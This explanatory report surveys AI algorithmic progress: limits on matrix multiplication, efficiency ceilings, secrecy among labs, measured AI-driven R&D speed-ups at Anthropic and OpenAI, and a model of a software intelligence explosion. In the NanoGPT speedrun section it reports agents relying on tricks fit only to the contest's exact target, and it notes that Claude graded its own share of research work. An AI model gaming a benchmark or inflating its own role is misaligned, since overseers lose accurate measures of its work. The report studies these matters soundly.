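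### A known floor: matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). There is now a computer-checked proof of the limit on how efficiently this can be done. The schoolbook method for two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected it to reach 2 eventually, since any method has to produce n² numbers.

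In November 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, having shown in October that 9/4 was achievable. It wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit method, which gets c + 2 polynomial products from c multiplications and repeats this step to build up the savings.

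The harder part was to show that no algorithm can be faster. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the proof assumes that a faster algorithm exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a network of calculations that checks whether all the items in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than the minimum size set by a separate proof, so the faster algorithm can't exist. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of OpenAI's Lean code, which two checking programs accepted.

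Large language models use matrices with sides of roughly 10⁴, for which the possible savings are:

| Method or exponent | Multiplications, ignoring constant factors | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook, 3 | 10¹² | None |
| Strassen, 2.81 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 6x |
| Proved limit, 9/4 | 10⁹ | 1,000x |
| Earlier hope, 2 | 10⁸ | 10,000x |

OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each size n, though the Lean proof doesn't cover this figure. For n = 10⁴ the minimum is 500 million, which would limit the saving from any method to 2,000x.

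Constant factors make the real savings far smaller. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning that its constants are so large that it would help only with impossibly large matrices. Strassen's method is more practical. It splits each matrix into blocks and replaces eight block multiplications with seven, which saves an eighth. Three rounds save a third, but they also require extra additions and more data movement.

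The proof therefore rules out a gain that developers were never close to getting. It also applies only to multiplying arbitrary matrices exactly, which training doesn't require. V3, for example, uses 8-bit numbers, and its router skips most of the network for each token. Developers have gained far more by avoiding multiplications than by doing the same ones faster.

The history of other algorithms suggests that fixed tasks often have little room left for efficiency gains. Forethought cites a study of many families of algorithms over several decades. On large problems, close to half showed essentially no improvement, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and about a quarter doubled more than once a year. Training an AI is a much looser task than sorting a list or multiplying matrices, because the developer can change the data, the network and the method. That is a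 reason to expect more room for improvement, but the argument rests on analogy and doesn't provide an estimate of how much.

### How a ceiling changes a forecast

Growth would slow well before efficiency reached its limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency, and reaches zero at the ceiling. In the standard law of motion, efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort in the long run. If effort keeps growing at a steady rate, efficiency growth therefore falls in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude left:

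g = g₀ × (1 − x/D)

Here g₀ is the starting growth rate, D is the starting distance to the ceiling in orders of magnitude, and x is the number of orders of magnitude researchers have already gained. If progress starts at 10x a year with six orders of magnitude left, it slows to 3.2x a year once researchers have gained three. With 13 left at the start, it would still be 5.9x a year after the same gain.

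The table shows the total gain in efficiency, assuming that growth adjusts immediately as r falls.

| Distance to the ceiling | 5 years, starting at 3x a year | 5 years, starting at 10x | 20 years, starting at 3x | 20 years, starting at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 44x | 270x | 750x | 990x |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 93x | 2,500x | 60,000x | 610,000x |
| 13 orders of magnitude | 150x | 14,000x | 5.8 million x | 16 billion x |

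Over five years, today's rate of progress usually matters more than the ceiling. If progress starts at 3x a year, moving the ceiling from 6 to 13 orders of magnitude away raises the total gain only from 93x to 150x. Starting at 10x a year with the nearer ceiling raises it to 2,500x. The distance to the ceiling matters more over twenty years. With only three orders of magnitude left, progress ends up close to the limit whether it starts at 3x or 10x a year. It could get there much sooner if AI systems sped up research.

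The assumption that r falls steadily is a guess. Chip density kept its exponential trend for four decades, so growth in efficiency might also stay steady until shortly before the limit and then drop sharply. It could also slow much earlier if researchers or compute run short. Steady progress today is compatible with either three or thirteen orders of magnitude of remaining improvement, so the recent trend is a poor guide to the ceiling.

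## Does secrecy at the leading companies slow the whole field?

Wherever the limit on algorithmic progress lies, researchers approach it faster if they can build on one another's discoveries. If a company keeps a new method secret, other companies have to rediscover it before they can use it, so the field progresses more slowly for the same effort.

### What sharing adds

Suppose four equal companies each discover enough in a year to become 1.5x more efficient. If their discoveries are all different and they share everything, each becomes 1.5⁴, or about 5.1x, more efficient. If they share nothing, each becomes only 1.5x more efficient. Sharing makes no difference if all four make the same discoveries.

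| Share of each company's discoveries that the other three also make | Yearly gain if all share | Yearly gain if none share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1x | 1.5x |
| Half | 2.8x | 1.5x |
| 90% | 1.7x | 1.5x |
| All | 1.5x | 1.5x |

Secrecy can also increase the overlap in companies' research. If they shared their plans, they could divide up the work rather than risk all running the same failed experiment.

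Secrecy may slow a company's progress only temporarily. A company that misses out on its rivals' ideas has easier ones left to find, so under the standard law of motion its pace gradually recovers as research effort keeps growing. If half of the discoveries overlap and β is 1, each company ends up 2.5x less efficient than it would have been with sharing, a delay of about ten months if efficiency grows 3x a year. With a β of 0.36, each ends up about 13x less efficient, a delay of a little over two years. If β is near zero, as results from the NanoGPT speedrun suggested, the pace hardly recovers.

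### When AI does some of the research

Sharing matters more once AI helps with research, because a better method then improves the AI researchers at every company that receives it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this feedback. In its model, a single developer's progress amplifies itself if the feedback strength exceeds 1, much as in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

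For several developers, Burtsev puts the strength of the feedback in a matrix, K. The entry K_ij is the boost that an improvement at developer j gives to research at developer i, divided by the rate at which progress gets harder for i. The group amplifies itself if the matrix's spectral radius, ρ(K), is above 1. For four equal companies, this is simply

ρ(K) = own feedback + 3 × feedback from each other company

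If a company's own feedback is 0.4 and it gets 0.25 from each of three others, the total is 1.15. The group is then self-amplifying, although no company would be by itself. If the companies stop sharing, the figure falls to 0.4.

Slower sharing limits how fast this amplification can go. However fast the research is, an improvement can grow by a factor of at most ρ(K) in the time it takes to come back as a better model. If ρ(K) is 1.15, the limit is 1.32x a year with a six-month delay and 1.15x a year with a one-year delay.

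Burtsev compares three scenarios, each with three developers or blocs. The last two columns count years from 2026.

| Scenario | Research effort | Feedback delay | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 16.5 years |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 12.6 years |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 years | 13.4 years |

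The open ecosystem reaches both milestones before the closed laboratories, with 20% less effort. No member of the open ecosystem can amplify progress alone, while the leading closed laboratory starts exactly at the threshold for doing so.

Burtsev chose the values to illustrate the mechanism, so these dates aren't forecasts. The scenarios also differ in effort and delay, not only in sharing. The model shows that a group can cross the threshold when none of its members does, but nobody has measured how much an improvement at one AI company helps another.

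### What companies publish

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, data sources and training compute. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave none of these, citing competition and safety as reasons. Anthropic's papers of 2021 and 2022 described models with up to 52 billion parameters, but the company didn't disclose Claude's size when it launched the model in March 2023. That month, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up the field.

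DeepMind's 2022 paper on Chinchilla gave the model's size and the amount of training data. Google's first report on Gemini, in December 2023, gave sizes only for the two smallest versions. By April 2025, Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to a Financial Times article quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher there said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely.

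More than half of the 317 AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025 had never played a leading role in a scientific paper, according to a study described in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The study leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many companies now use instead of journals.

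The leading companies have resumed some disclosure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the prediction errors of the company's models after pre-training. He acknowledged that this would help competitors, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important. Twelve days later, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gave the same kind of data for Anthropic. These figures show how well the models predict text, which is much less useful to a rival than knowing how to train them. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets.

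Several Chinese developers remain much more open. DeepSeek published detailed technical reports on V4 and V4.1-Flash in 2026. In July, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all open-weight and from Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Open weights reveal a model's design, but not its training data or the failed experiments behind it.

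This openness could end, because companies change their policies. Epoch AI reports that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1's success, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving toward closed models. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, at least at first.

### How much leaks anyway

Secrecy does little to slow the field when discoveries leak quickly. If every discovery reached the other companies after six months, they would receive as many each year as they would with full sharing. They would be up to half a year behind but would progress at nearly the same rate.

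Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months rests on a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is better than the closed one. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the lag rose to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 8–10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4–6 on public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6–7 months for cyber abilities in October 2026.

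The gaps between closed companies' models are even smaller. Between February 5 and April 8, 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index. The companies may have learned each other's methods, found the same ones independently or reached similar scores in different ways. If they found the same methods independently, their work overlaps heavily, and sharing results would add little.

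**Distillation**, or training on another model's answers, can spread abilities without spreading methods. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 11 times less training compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Moonshot is unlikely to have found an 11x gain alone in that time, and Anthropic has accused it of training on Claude's answers. Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax, which Anthropic also accused, may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But a company that copies a model's answers doesn't learn how to train a better one. Leading companies can also prevent distillation by keeping their best models to themselves.

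**Staff moves** spread methods between companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind was struggling to keep its top researchers in August 2026, and that the start-up Ineffable Intelligence announced in September that it had hired DeepMind veterans. But higher pay tends to draw researchers towards the leading companies. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China, the American salaries are about twice as high.

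Outsiders can also rediscover unpublished methods quickly, as DeepSeek did with R1. Despite limited public information, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what they need and still have to work to rediscover it. Even a company that learned a method on the day of a rival's release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it. The leaders also learn from the followers' published work. Overall, the evidence suggests that most important methods spread within a year, so secrecy probably delays the field by months rather than years.

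### Does secrecy pay for more research?

Secrecy might even speed up progress by giving companies more reason to fund research. A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it, because a patent stops others from selling the drug. The AI researcher Nur Ahmed, whom 许 quotes, says AI companies often gain little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the Transformer, but according to the ethicist Mohamed Abdalla, nobody paid Google for the patents. Anson Ho writes for Epoch AI that research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable. If rivals could copy every result immediately, investors would have less reason to fund expensive experiments.

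Complete secrecy would need to bring in a great deal of extra money to make up for the progress lost when companies stop sharing discoveries. In the four-company example with half of the discoveries overlapping, each company would have to discover 2.5 times as much to progress as fast as it would with sharing. With a λ of 0.5, that would take about six times the research effort.

The argument works better for a short delay, which slows the field only slightly and may be enough to make research profitable. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert observes that people still pay for the most intelligent model even as open ones improve, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A lead of a few months can therefore earn a lot of money.

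The record is compatible with this argument but doesn't prove it. The leading companies had already become much more secretive by April 2024, and scores on Epoch AI's index rose about twice as fast after that month as before it. But spending on AI grew for many reasons, and Chinese companies have kept investing while giving their models away. Nobody has measured how much of the leaders' research depends on keeping the results secret.

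### What forecasters can't see

Forecasters can mistake growing secrecy for a slowdown, because many of their estimates rely on public methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published recipes and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data brought a 12x efficiency gain and better recipes brought 3.7x, for a combined gain of about 44x in six years, or 1.9x a year. This is well below the usual estimate of 3x a year. Secret methods, the small scale of the experiments and the omission of post-training may explain the difference. If companies stopped publishing altogether, estimates like this one would show almost no progress, however fast private methods improved.

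Growing secrecy would also raise estimates of r when research effort is measured by the number of papers, because that number would grow more slowly than the effort itself.

Outsiders can miss a large change in a company's rate of progress for months. OpenAI measured how well 13 of its models predicted unseen code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The change came in February, but OpenAI didn't publish the data until November. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calls the release rare evidence from a closed company that pre-training is still improving.

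In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw thinks the acceleration may be mostly a backlog of earlier research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. If gw is right, OpenAI was finding better methods all along, so the curve understated its progress before 2026 and overstated it afterwards. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so the curve can't show how much of the improvement came from algorithms.

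Benchmark scores can also miss progress because they mostly cover released models. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some staff think their companies' unreleased models are too dangerous to release. If companies hold back more of their best models, public scores could level off while the best models keep improving.

When progress in public methods slows, a forecaster can check whether open models are falling further behind the leading companies' models. The lag would shrink if the leaders had also slowed, because followers would catch up, but it would grow if the leaders were still improving and sharing less. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months for 2023–2025 to four months in early 2026. This small increase is only weak evidence of growing secrecy, because a shortage of chips in China would also lengthen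 the lag.

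## How much has AI already sped up algorithmic research?

Leading AI companies now use AI for most of their coding and much of their experimental work, but that doesn't show how much AI has sped up their research. An engineer can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. The best estimate of the effect on progress comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at the company. Most other evidence measures how much work AI does or how productive people feel.

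### Code, tasks and tokens

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

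Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic is very unlikely to have assigned someone to the problem for that long, so AI didn't save the company four years of research.

Claude has improved most at reaching a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3x faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52x faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these results don't mean that real training runs would speed up by a similar amount.

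Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step, and had Claude models suggest one after seeing only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

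In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research and development is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and graded them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from high-level instructions while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

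Claude also did the grading, so the index could reflect how it rates its own role. The index also measures a share of tasks rather than a speed-up. If the 26% of tasks had once taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, output would be 1.35 times as high (1/0.74). The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with other tasks, or lower, because supervising AI takes time.

OpenAI reports equally heavy use. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

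Researchers at OpenAI were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, when the company began counting, though its stock of compute had grown too. Agents still needed a lot of guidance, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures do, since the tasks that are hardest to automate will increasingly delay the rest.

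### What employees report

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was 4x, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR found about 2x in its work on self-reported productivity, and also urged caution.

People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up, so their own estimates are poor evidence of the actual effect. In METR's early-2025 trial, AI slowed programmers down by about 20%, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster. They were less used to AI tools than Anthropic's staff are now, and the tools were much worse, so people may not make the same error today.

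METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey about Claude Opus 4.6 for having too few respondents and too few answer options, for how it framed the questions, and for counting one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of other evidence.

A deeper problem is that the 4x figure could mean several things, as Ryan Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. AI might be as useful as having every employee think, write and hold meetings four times as fast. It might be as useful as having four times as many employees, which would help much less. Or last week's work might have taken four times as long without AI, an even weaker claim if employees picked tasks that AI made easy.

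Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview made staff only about 1.55x faster in the strictest sense. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

### How much research does 8x the code produce?

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out the productivity gain from the amount of code instead of from opinions. Suppose researchers once spent half their time coding, and that research output depends equally on code and everything else:

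research output = √(code × other work)

If code rises 8-fold and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or 2.8x.

Kwa found that this result barely depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because researchers could at most double the time they spend on everything else. An 8-fold rise therefore suggests that the extra code is useful even without a matching amount of other work.

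That inference fails if the code researchers write isn't worth much. AI tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2x and 2.6x as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for this extra length with a middle value of 1.8x lowers Anthropic's 8x to about 4.4x, and the research gain to 2.1x. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that AI code might be 1.5x as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5x as much useful code and a research gain of 1.6x.

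Kwa's central estimate is a speedup of about 2.5x from coding agents alone. It assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, although some may code more because AI has made it more enjoyable. It also leaves out any help from AI with reading, planning or analysis, which would raise the figure. Kwa's argument makes a speedup above 2x plausible for mid-2026, but the data on lines of code can't establish it.

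### Agents and people on the same budget

METR has also compared AI agents with people directly, using what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would improve something by the same amount. The agent would improve it more on a smaller budget, and the person would on a larger one.

In July 2026, METR reported a test of six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, where it estimated that a 1% gain costs about $2,500 when humans do the work. Each model started from a record set in March and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 chips for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up on retesting. The other four had horizons of $600 to about $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. A successful human entry typically gains about as much.

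The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people could find a 1% gain for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120. If the same gain cost them $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400.

The contest's maintainer estimated that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up came from changes worth accepting. Some of the rest relied on tricks that would work only for the contest's exact target. The agents mostly adjusted existing settings, which the maintainer described as "mostly fiddling with knobs". However, GPT-5.5 examined how long each training step took and found a useful improvement in how the program loads its data.

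Agents working alone had therefore contributed little to this contest, but the result does not show how much they help a skilled person. The test also predates Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Horizons had already risen from zero for GPT-5 to thousands of dollars for the best models METR tested, so the July result is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### Have public discoveries accelerated?

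If AI were greatly speeding up the search for better algorithms everywhere, public records might show it. In August 2026, METR looked for changes in the rate of discovery in several fields, treating 2026 as the likely turning point.

Security research accelerated sharply. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 36 vulnerabilities by late June, compared with 9 in all of 2025. Mathematics probably accelerated too, although METR found the acceleration hard to measure. For example, researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers in July, up from 377 in January, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their importance.

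Seven long-running optimisation efforts followed by METR showed no clear acceleration. They included the NanoGPT speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and a contest to train a small image classifier quickly. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and its developers credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In the image contest, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which was not an unusually large improvement by past standards.

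Later, in October 2026, OpenAI's models lowered one of the seven, the exponent of matrix multiplication, by about 30 times as much as people had since 1990. Evidence of no acceleration can therefore quickly go out of date.

METR's comparison may also miss most of the relevant improvements, because AI companies keep many of them secret. The few gains they announce are modest. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped make text generation over 15% more efficient. The public record is good evidence against a large speed-up across all algorithmic work by mid-2026, but weak evidence about the companies with the best models and the most compute.

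### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR studied progress inside Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

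METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work could be slower.

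The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it, including those of unreleased models, have risen 1.9x as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5x to 2.8x). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that an earlier estimate, made before METR added the newest internal models, was about 1.7x. From the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos brought a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend.

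The result also depends on the method, and other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4x. One explanation is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would mean the comparison understates its progress.

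| Estimate for Anthropic | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index, October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9x | 1.5x–2.8x (95%) |
| The same index with other methods of analysis | – | 1.1x–2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x | – |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x | 1.3x–3x |

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but thinks that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) suggests that one of these causes was reinforcement learning, which let the same research effort produce more progress.

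In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply AI has made overall progress about 1.7x as fast. That would put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although events in 2025 had run behind it.

Readers can't check the most important steps because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that the removed material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the full version. METR and Anthropic's researchers had the full evidence but remained uncertain how to interpret much of it.

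Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August, it said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97x from one of Anthropic's indicators, so the two estimates aren't independent.

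According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. This makes it less likely that the evaluators read a speed-up into ambiguous data. The assessment is still an informed judgement about one company, with no comparison group of researchers working without AI.

### Why faster researchers speed up progress less

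If AI made every researcher four times as fast, the company's chips would still take as long as before to run each experiment. Redwood Research gives Greenblatt's rough formula for the effect:

pace of algorithmic progress = (researcher speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

With the same compute, researchers who work 4x as fast make algorithmic progress about 2.1x as fast. Overall AI progress speeds up by less again, because part of it comes from larger training runs, which don't grow any faster. Greenblatt attributes about a third of progress to compute and two-thirds to algorithms, so

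pace of AI progress = ⅔ × pace of algorithmic progress + ⅓

which comes to about 1.8x. The table applies both formulas to the estimates of researcher speed.

| Researcher speed | Algorithmic progress | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview) | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2.5x (Kwa, from lines of code) | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 4x (Anthropic's poll) | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 5.3x (needed to double overall progress) | 2.5x | 2x |
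| 12x (later informal reports by Anthropic staff) | 3.9x | 2.9x |

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for the exponent on researcher speed. Across that range, the 4x figure in Anthropic's poll would make overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

The formulas also leave out diminishing returns, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would at first require each researcher to work 4x to 9x faster. She thinks the speed-up needed may have risen to about 10x after several months of faster progress. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x from the company's internal models. The two figures are encouragingly close, but Cotra's is very uncertain, and people have overestimated their own speed before.

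Anthropic had expected the requirement to be much higher. When it reported the 4x poll result, it estimated that AI would have to help roughly ten times as much, or about 40x, to double overall progress. In Greenblatt's formula, a 40x requirement would correspond to an exponent of only about 0.25 on researcher speed, meaning compute would matter far more than labour. If METR is right about October, either the requirement was well below 40x or AI had become much more helpful within months.

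Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of experiment compute prevents extra labour from speeding up research. For example, Anthropic may already have passed the 2x ceiling implied by an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights on compute and labour. Less severe limits remain possible, because compute might not become a bottleneck until labour has grown much further.

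### The best current range

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x implies that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.2x to 2.6x as fast, with 1.7x as a central estimate. The effect on algorithmic progress must be larger, because AI has little influence on how fast training compute grows:

algorithmic speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / s

Here s is the share of progress that comes from algorithms. At the central estimate, the algorithmic speed-up is about 2x if s is two-thirds and 2.4x if s is one-half. Across METR's whole range, the algorithmic speed-up runs from about 1.4x to 4x. The lower part of that range deserves serious weight because the comparison that includes all developers gives an overall speed-up of only 1.4x, or about 1.5x for algorithms after other causes are removed.

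These multipliers work like the uplift in *AI 2027*, so doubling a pace of 3x a year gives 9x a year. A rate measured during 2026 already includes the speed-up, so forecasters should apply the multipliers only to a rate from before AI contributed much, such as the 3x estimate, whose data end in 2023.

Nobody has made a comparable assessment of another company. Judging by the published figures for Anthropic, OpenAI's researchers use agents at least as heavily as Anthropic's do. But smaller developers have less compute for agents and no access to the leaders' unreleased models, so the speed-up across the whole field is probably smaller than at Anthropic.

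## What happens to the pace if AI does all the research?

The speed-up at Anthropic came while people still supervised the research. If AI research were fully automated, AI systems would do every task in improving AI software, and each improvement would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. If each round of improvement came faster than the last, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, a large, self-reinforcing acceleration driven by software alone.

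### The condition for an explosion

In the standard law of motion, efficiency grows at the rate

g_A = E^λ / A^β

While people do the research, effort E depends mainly on hiring. Once AI does all of it, effort depends on A. If A doubles, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

g_A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

When λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each gain in efficiency speeds up the next. When r is below 1, growth slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. When r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate.

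In their paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson illustrate this with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first, the chips can run one researcher. Its first two papers double efficiency, so the chips can then run two.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed if returns diminish steeply | 2 | 6 | 18 |
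| Time taken | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Papers needed if returns diminish mildly | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Time taken | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the one before. In the mild case, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so something outside the model must eventually slow progress.

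### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress might accelerate. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumed that efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months.

1. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency makes growth 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the last.
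3. Growth becomes ten times as fast after log₂(10) / 0.39, or about 8.5, doublings.
4. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

The ninth doubling takes about two weeks. At ten times today's pace, AI would make a year's worth of progress in about five weeks.

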